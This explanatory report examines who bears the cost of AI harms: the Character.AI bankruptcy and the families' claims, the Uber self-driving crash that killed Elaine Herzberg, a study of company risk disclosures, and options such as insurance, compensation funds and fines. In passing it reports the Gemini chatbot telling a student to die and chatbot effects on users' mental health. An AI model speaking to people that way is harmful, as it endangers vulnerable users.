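Claimants who reach a settlement can still collect only what the company is able to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal, computing and staff costs, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

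At that point the five settlements were neither final nor paid, according to *Character.AI ist insolvent* on the German site F-NEWS, which cites Reuters. Garcia's case ended that same month. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that it was settled and dismissed, but a dismissal does not show who paid her or how much.

Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, and a family with an unpaid claim joins the other creditors. Lenders with security over the company's assets and the costs of the bankruptcy itself are usually paid first. If, to use invented figures, $20 million were then left for creditors owed a total of $100 million, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million.

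The family cannot expect the rest from the buyer. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows, according to the court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The product can then continue under a new owner without its old liabilities. The purpose is to leave more for the creditors, since buyers would offer less for a business that came with lawsuits.

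*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs, a new company, would take over the platform, and Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence and certain other assets. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* gives the cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid as $24.7 million. Together, the two sales would bring in $44.7 million, enough to cover about five months of the company's earlier losses. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December state attorneys general asked for a week's delay.

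Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* in the Swedish outlet Realtid. Creditors have no claim on those salaries. The judge did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, so their liability remains an open question. The bankruptcy also does not automatically end claims against Google. The families may recover more from a co-defendant with money than from the company that ran the chatbot.

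### Elaine Herzberg and the safety driver

A rich company can pay for a failure, but its ability to pay does not determine who is blamed. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking when Uber's software was driving and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in, but Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

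The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

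Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test, and no settlement could make up for her death. Vasquez was at fault, but she was also the last safeguard, because her employer had removed the others or never built them. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A company that tells customers to check every answer its chatbot gives puts them in a milder version of the same position. For example, if a lawyer files a citation that the chatbot invented, the judge will penalise the lawyer.

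### Which harms become a cost to the company

Herzberg's family had an obvious claim against a company they could name, but many people harmed by AI do not. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for evidence of this in companies' financial filings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so they have to report harm to a stranger only if it might become expensive for them.

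The researchers collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies, dated from January 2015 to September 2026. They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and the models' labels closely matched those a person gave to samples of each. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the researchers checked whether any company responsible had already warned of that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it warned of the risk or reported the incident afterwards.

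| | Warned beforehand | Did not warn beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

So in half the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. In November 2024, the Gemini chatbot made by Google, which Alphabet owns, told a student to die, a kind of harm Alphabet had warned of in its filings. But no Alphabet filing mentioned the kind of risk that occurred the same month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

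Chance does not explain why disclosure covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned beforehand of 29% of harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data.

Companies have been disclosing more. The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, that share fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

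The method favors companies, because one general sentence about inaccurate AI can count as a warning for many different incidents. Only 23 incidents led a company to revise an existing warning to mention what had happened, and companies themselves reported only 33, or 1.7%, in securities filings. This last figure does not measure who discovered the failure, since a company might have found a fault through its own monitoring, repaired it and decided that investors did not need to know.

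The pattern suggests that a company bears the cost of a harm when a particular person can complain or sue. Someone whose private data leaks can do that, but nobody in particular can sue over a less reliable supply of news. Discrimination and privacy fall in between, with no disclosure for roughly 55% to 64% of incidents. Fraud also fits the pattern. Companies failed to disclose it in 42% of cases, most of which involved misuse by someone else, such as scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bear those losses, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

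This reading is plausible but unproven, because the data cover disclosures, not costs. A missing warning could mean that the harm cost the company nothing or that the company didn't disclose the cost. Company size may also matter. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72, although many of these incidents injured workers or failed customers.

### Other ways of moving the cost

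A company that pays for only part of the harm has reason to prevent only part of it. Suppose a failure costs each affected person A dollars and the company ends up compensating a share c of them. Monitoring that reduces the number affected from N to M saves the company

c × A × (N − M).

In the earlier illustration, better reporting cut the number of people affected from 2,200 to 400. If each person would have lost $1,000, the better reporting prevents $1.8 million of harm. But if only one in 50 is ever compensated, the company saves just $36,000 in compensation, so a $100,000 monitor looks like a waste of money to the company. The main ways of paying for harm differ in how much they raise c and in which people they leave out.

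| Method | Which harmed people it reaches | Incentive to find failures early |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and credits | Paying customers, including some who never complained | Weak, because a fee is usually much smaller than the harm |
| Lawsuits | People who notice, can prove their case and can wait | Strong for severe harm, but may discourage record-keeping |
| Liability insurance | The same people, even if the company later fails | Depends on whether safer companies pay less |
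| Compensation fund | Anyone who meets its criteria, without proving fault | Weak if every company pays the same levy |
| Fines | Nobody directly | Strong if the fine reflects the harm, including harm spread thinly |

Refunds are quick and need no proof. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic reset usage limits for every subscriber. This restored some of what customers had paid for, but it did not make up for the working days they had lost. A credit also does not help a third party who has no account.

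Insurance makes an existing right to compensation worth more, because a policy can still pay after the insured company has gone bankrupt, but it doesn't create that right. It can also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. An insurer can counter this by charging careful developers less or by requiring developers to monitor their products. To set prices this way, it has to distinguish careful developers from lucky ones, and public incident counts are too incomplete to be a good basis for that.

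The best-known model for a fund is the US programme for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in 1986. A vaccine tax pays for it, at 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People do not have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury or that anyone was careless if the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination. In return, the law restricts their right to sue the manufacturer.

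A similar fund might suit some AI injuries, such as crashes involving driverless cars, where there is a known event and a medical record. It would work badly for the rejected applicant, who does not know anything happened, and for a chatbot's effect on someone's mental health, where no official list could settle the cause. The vaccine tax is also the same for a safe manufacturer as for a less safe one, so the pressure for safety has to come mainly from the regulators who license vaccines. A fund for AI could charge more to companies whose products do more harm. It would also give companies less reason to hide what went wrong than lawsuits do, because they would have less to fear in court.

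Allmendinger and colleagues favour fines because they can address harms that no individual can sue over. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI. The money normally goes to the state, not to the people harmed. Regulators can also require remedies other than fines. Jones describes a 2022 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a weight-loss company destroy models it had built with children's data.

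Outside pressure seems to change what companies do. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues credit changes like these to regulators, courts and the press rather than to the companies' disclosures to investors.

Pressure can also discourage companies from writing down what they find, as McGregor fears. Strict liability reduces this problem but does not remove it. A company pays for a defect whether or not it knew about it, and finding the defect early means fewer people to compensate, but an internal report could still help a claimant prove the defect.

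The EU's new directive, by contrast, presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence. Matheson therefore advises manufacturers to keep safety records and make sure they can find them. But a court can order a company to hand over only the records it has, and a company that never kept a log isn't withholding one. The AI Act would partly close this gap by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU has postponed that requirement until at least December 2027.
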